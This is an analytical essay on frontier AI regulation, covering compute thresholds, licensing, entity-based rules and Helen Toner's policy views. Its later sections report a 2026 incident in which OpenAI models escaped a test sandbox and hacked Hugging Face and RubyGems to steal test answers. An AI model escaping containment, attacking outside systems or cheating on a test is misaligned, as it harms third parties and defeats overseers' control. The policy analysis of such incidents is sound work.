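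The same disagreement appears in the 2026 debate over a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover far smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November, Sacks said that the threshold was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. Kaplan's disclosure days later weakens that comparison, because any Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The concern about startups still applies, since their training runs can also grow past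 a fixed threshold.

Some researchers are looking for a measure closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned of drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A loss limit alone could therefore miss some of the abilities that most concern regulators.

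### Would licensing concentrate power?

Howard argues that a better threshold would not help, because regulating development at all is a mistake. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A developer who has to guarantee safety can therefore offer the public only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while its own staff keep the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those insiders will have a huge advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them, and they could increase it by using the full model to build the next one. A licensing board would add to the problem by deciding who may compete.

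Howard would regulate uses instead. People who cause harm with a model would be liable for it, companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would protect likely targets, such as machines that print DNA. He argues that making models widely available would let many more people find and fix dangers. He also doubts that limits on training compute are enforceable, since volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a model.

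Anderljung and colleagues concede part of this, writing that licensing could centralise power in licensed companies and that anyone designing regulation should actively combat its tendency to strengthen incumbents. To limit capture, they suggest involving many interest groups, relying on independent experts and requiring a waiting period before regulators take jobs in the industry. They also warn that premature rules could become entrenched or hold back safety research. They still conclude that uncertainty should not delay action, though Howard responds that perhaps it should.

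Competition law and wider access to low-risk systems would help customers and smaller companies, but these safeguards do not address his main point, because outsiders still would not get the full version of the most powerful models. Liability, however, works poorly when the harm is a pandemic or the culprit is unknown. Anderljung and colleagues want development rules only for models whose possible harms are too severe to remedy afterwards, and for those models their case is stronger than his.

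Howard's claim that developing a model cannot itself be harmful is also harder to defend since 2026, when agents that OpenAI itself was running broke into Hugging Face. He could reply that running a model is a use, but then rules about use would have to cover what developers do internally, and the distinction between use and development would matter little.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes highly capable models remain expensive to train. They would put more effort into regulating uses and defending against attacks if millions of people could build such models. That is close to what Howard recommends, so the two sides agree more than their tone suggests about what would justify a different approach. Training runs a little below 10^26 operations are still far beyond an individual's budget, so individuals still could not build frontier models by the end of 2026.

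### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed another way to decide whom the rules should cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2025, they argue that the law should focus on the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. For example, the rules could be triggered by a company's yearly spending on AI research and development instead of the compute used for one model.

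They argue that many of the risks depend on how a company behaves across all its work. It may protect its research secrets badly or use a powerful system internally without enough supervision, and neither problem is tied to a single released model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability as developers find other ways to improve their systems. A spending test would exempt small startups, which addresses Sacks's complaint, and would cover Anthropic whether or not a particular Claude model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

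The idea is compatible with much of the earlier work. Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote that a government could license either an activity or the company carrying it out, and a company-wide duty to report could supply information for Toner and Fist's registry. But a company might move spending to affiliates to stay below the limit, as bank customers split their transactions. A spending test would also miss a small company that trains a dangerous model two years behind the frontier, and a laboratory with a dangerous biology model. To cover them, a government would still need some rule about the models themselves.

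## Toner's policy views from 2024 to 2026

### The 2024 Senate testimony

In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included Toner, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. Ten months later, Toner (2024) told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that her time at OpenAI had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

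She argued from incentives and did not describe a particular guardrail that had failed. Companies trying to build AI as capable as people need billions of dollars and scarce researchers, and they compete for both by moving fast. There is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, so nobody can say how much safety testing is enough. At some companies, she said, the launch date therefore determines how much safety work gets done. She asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. Her argument does not depend on her account of OpenAI, because well-meaning executives elsewhere would face the same pressure.

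AI companies often say it is too early to regulate because the science of safety is immature. Toner replied that this had not stopped them from building and selling ever more capable systems. She proposed six measures that Congress could start on immediately:

- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, covering training data, testing, risk management, internal deployment and real-world incidents;
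- funding for research on measuring AI and making it safe;
- support for third-party audits, for example by requiring some of them and creating a federal authority to license auditors;
- protection for employees who raise safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover;
- more technical experts in government;
- clearer rules about who is liable when AI causes harm.

Several of these views have counterparts in the earlier papers. The 2020 report recommended audits, incident sharing and funding for interpretability research. The 2023 paper proposed reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. These similarities don't show that Toner took her views from either paper. She also went further on auditors than the 2020 report, which expressed doubts about licensing them.

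She also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce as AI advanced. She based this on the "if-then commitment", in which a developer promises specific precautions if its models reach a specific level of capability. The 2023 paper similarly treated licensing as a reserve option. Such a plan works only if someone notices when the condition has been met, so she called better information for government a prerequisite for adaptive policy.

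One of her more concrete suggestions was for Congress to write the government's new reporting requirements for advanced AI into law. Congress did not, and four months later President Trump rescinded the executive order that the requirements were based on.

### Adaptation buffers instead of nonproliferation

In her spring 2025 post *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that trying to keep dangerous AI models from most people indefinitely would be ineffective and would threaten freedom. Some people who worry about misuse favor this approach, including Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose paper called for tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts most of their premises, agreeing that AI may make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that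 society cannot reliably stop them.

Her reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous capability first costs $100 million to train and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it costs about $1.2 million (100 million / 3^4), and after seven years about $46,000. A government can monitor the few organisations that can spend $100 million on a model, but to stop everyone who can spend $46,000, it would have to monitor a large part of the population.

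Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors could guard the mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She therefore separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A policy with a frontier target applies to the most advanced systems at any given time, which remain expensive and easy to find. One with a fixed-capability target is meant to control a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, however cheap that ability becomes. Preventing terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability target, so restrictions on access can only delay the problem.

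Toner calls the delay between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. The delay is still useful because defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and help infrastructure operators rework their security. Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these measures as a sketch.

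Delaying open release or forecasting a capability before it is demonstrated would lengthen the buffer. If a company demonstrates a capability in January 2027 and anyone can download a model that has it by January 2029, defenders have 24 months. Delaying open release by six months would give them 30, and a reliable forecast six months before the demonstration would bring the total to 36. Toner supports both approaches, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. She thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun.

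Her argument does not apply to policies that track the frontier, so she sees a possible role for export controls on the chips used in huge computing clusters, and for chip features that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. It also does not apply to loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI system itself. People have long adapted to the misuse of new tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. She also admits that adaptation might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years.

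Anderljung and colleagues also worried about proliferation, which is one reason they wanted precautions before release, but they welcomed efforts to harden society against misuse as well. In practice, then, they and Toner disagree mostly about how long restrictions can work. Toner's cost argument is a problem for any lasting restriction based on the 2023 paper's definition of frontier AI, because that definition depends on how dangerous a model is, which corresponds to a fixed level of capability, but it is less of a problem for a temporary restriction. She observes that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view.

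### Dynamist and stasist rules

In May 2025 she put her objection in more general terms in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025), borrowing a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel favours "dynamism", a world of constant invention and competition, over "stasis", in which central authorities value stability and control. Stasist rules prescribe what to do in each new situation and may require people with new ideas to justify them to a board.

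Postrel lists five features of dynamist rules. Such rules let people act on their own knowledge. They apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways. They allow credible and lasting commitments, protect criticism and competition, and let people set up competing systems of more detailed rules.

Toner counts "the short-lived push in 2023" for licences to train frontier models among the stasist tendencies in AI safety. She notes that the 2023 paper offered licensing as only one of several options, but that policy specialists concerned with existential risk treated it as a standard recommendation for months. In a footnote, she recalls helping to organise two workshops in August 2023 that found licensing infeasible, "at least at that time".

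That footnote repeats the practical objection from her article with Fist. That objection could disappear as regulators gained expertise, but the objection that the idea is stasist would remain, because even a skilled regulator would be deciding who may build what. She does not say that she would oppose a training licence in all circumstances, but by 2025 she had more reasons to oppose one than in 2023.

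Toner thinks transparency fits Postrel's list well because it gives people information to act on and makes criticism easier. Audits help make commitments credible, and open models let many people use, test and study AI. She still wants "some precautionary friction" before developers release frontier models openly, and calls this a narrow exception. This is the same policy as lengthening an adaptation buffer. She does not say how long the delay should last or who would enforce it.

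Toner credits Howard with taking both advanced AI and the danger of concentrated power seriously. But she argues that a world in which AI systems make the decisions and people are dead or powerless would not be dynamic either, however inventive its economy. She therefore considers it necessary to prevent that outcome, but thinks that doing so by giving a few people enormous power would also be a failure. She says she doesn't really have solutions.

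The distinction is more useful for identifying a policy's drawbacks than for choosing a policy. For example, an audit that informs the public looks dynamist, but the same audit works as a licence if the law requires a company to pass it before releasing a model.

### AI use inside the companies

The 2023 paper gave internal use as a reason to regulate development, and Toner included internal deployment in her 2024 list of transparency requirements. Internal deployment became central to her work in 2026.

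In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on using AI to speed up AI research, with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported the findings the following January. Toner is the first of 14 authors and one of six marked as workshop organisers or lead drafters, so her role is clearer than in the 2020 report.

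Companies were already using their best models to help build better ones, often before releasing them. One participant from an AI company had used internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models. Toner and colleagues warn that as AI does more of this work, people may understand and control less of the research, and those outside the companies may have less time to respond to its results. In the most extreme scenario, each improvement speeds up the next and AI capabilities grow explosively.

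Participants disagreed about how likely that was. Some expected rapid progress towards full automation, while others expected a plateau. Because the two groups made different assumptions about how research works, new data might not settle the argument. Participants still wanted more data, such as the size of the tasks researchers hand over to AI and the gap between a company's best internal and public models.

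That gap also affects adaptation buffers. If a company keeps a powerful model to itself for a year, the capability may spread later, but defenders cannot use the extra time unless they know the model exists. A policy of adapting to new capabilities therefore depends on knowing what companies have developed but not released.

Workshop participants did not settle on strong recommendations. Some with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues caution that strict disclosure laws could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share.

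Toner (2026) took a firmer position in April in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The hearing was about Chinese theft of American technology, and she argued that companies should not use that threat as an excuse for secrecy. In her view, outsiders most need information such as test results, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions sufficient, and how far AI is automating its research, while thieves and competitors are more interested in model weights and training methods. She distinguished disclosure to the public, to the government and to an auditor, so that sensitive facts need not go to everyone. She also supported Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

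Her claim that the two kinds of information barely overlap is mostly convincing, but less so for companies' internal use of AI. Her January report had said that how a company uses AI in its research could be important to its competitive advantage. Private disclosure to the government or an auditor would suit that information better than publication.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, KQED reported, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role days later.

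Toner (2026) responded in *Fortune* on 28 July with *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. The White House had begun, in effect, to require safety tests before companies released their most advanced models. Toner argued that such tests miss the period when a company is using a model internally. She compared AI companies to banks, chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. Regulators oversee the internal operations of all three, as well as their products.

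As a first step, she suggested regularly running the existing pre-release tests on the best models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. In the longer run, governments could borrow from other industries. Banks have resident examiners, regulators who work full time inside their offices, whereas METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Biology has containment standards that get stricter as the material gets more dangerous. Incident reporting rules would let companies learn from each other's failures.

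With regular tests, the government would learn about dangerous abilities earlier, but testing alone would not have stopped this breach, which happened during a test, so containment standards would also be needed. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, then an upcoming model, later that summer after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company made that decision on its own, and under Toner's proposal outsiders would also learn of such a finding.

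She called the breach the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. It later emerged that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software repository, in May, so that claim has not held up. The earlier attack strengthens her broader point about how little outsiders knew.

Toner continued to discuss these subjects in the press. CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) notes that she contributed to a *TIME* article of 7 August on automating AI research. Other CSET notices list a *New York Times* interview about AI systems that hack and deceive people, and a CNBC appearance that covered calls to slow AI development. These notices do not indicate whether she supports a slowdown.

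### Did any law require disclosure?

Toner wrote in *Fortune* that no current policy on frontier AI risks would have required anyone to alert the public or even a government body. According to the agency in charge, this was true in California. Under the state's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a frontier developer has 15 days to notify the Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident". Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

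The threshold for reporting is high. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual physical harm. For example, a developer does not have to report losing control of a model unless someone dies or is injured. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it is unclear from public information whether training the main model in the breach took that many.

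California's law does address internal use, by requiring large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it. "Blind spot" is still a fair description of the law's result, though not of its intent, because the summaries cover only the assessments a company chooses to do, and a company that looks less carefully has less to report.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require developers to report critical safety incidents. LawAI says it is "far from clear" whether either law, or SB 53, covered this incident, so Toner's statement was too confident about New York and Illinois.

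It was least accurate about Europe. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property and would leave out most hacking. But the Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI signed, neither of which is legally binding, both add serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, companies must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

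It is also uncertain whether the Act covers the whole incident, because the Act applies to models on the EU market and OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that did most of the damage. OpenAI released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part.

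OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office but did not report the RubyGems attack, which suggests that companies may read the duty narrowly when its scope is unclear. So there was a reasonable case that European law required OpenAI to tell a regulator, though not the public. Toner was most concerned about incidents involving only unreleased models, which would be harder to bring under the Act.

A California executive order calls for redefining critical safety incidents to include loss of control, and OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. LawAI recommends requiring developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, even if it causes no harm, and extending this duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, regardless of training compute.

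### Defence and verification

A sceptic could argue from the breach that controls on AI systems will fail, so governments should concentrate on protecting likely targets. Toner's argument about adaptation buffers supports much of this view when the risk is misuse. Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, so forecasts help little unless people act on them.

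But defence cannot replace oversight of internal models. Defenders need to know what they will face, and Hugging Face could not test its systems against a model that OpenAI had not released. Toner also doubts that adaptation would work against systems more capable than people. How much weight that doubt deserves depends partly on how one interprets the incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community has largely seen them as a crisis of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They propose a view between that community's and that of cybersecurity specialists.

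A critic could also say that Toner asks for too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors with deep access to non-public information, because a company's own disclosures may be incomplete or wrong. California's quarterly summaries have this weakness. LawAI wants the state to be able to demand records and testimony and, with help from outside experts, examine the systems involved.

Toner has supported third-party audits since at least 2023, and resident examiners could check much of what a company told them. The criticism applies to her first step, however, because she does not say who would run the quarterly tests. If the companies ran the tests alone, the government would still rely on them to choose the right model, test it properly and report the results honestly.
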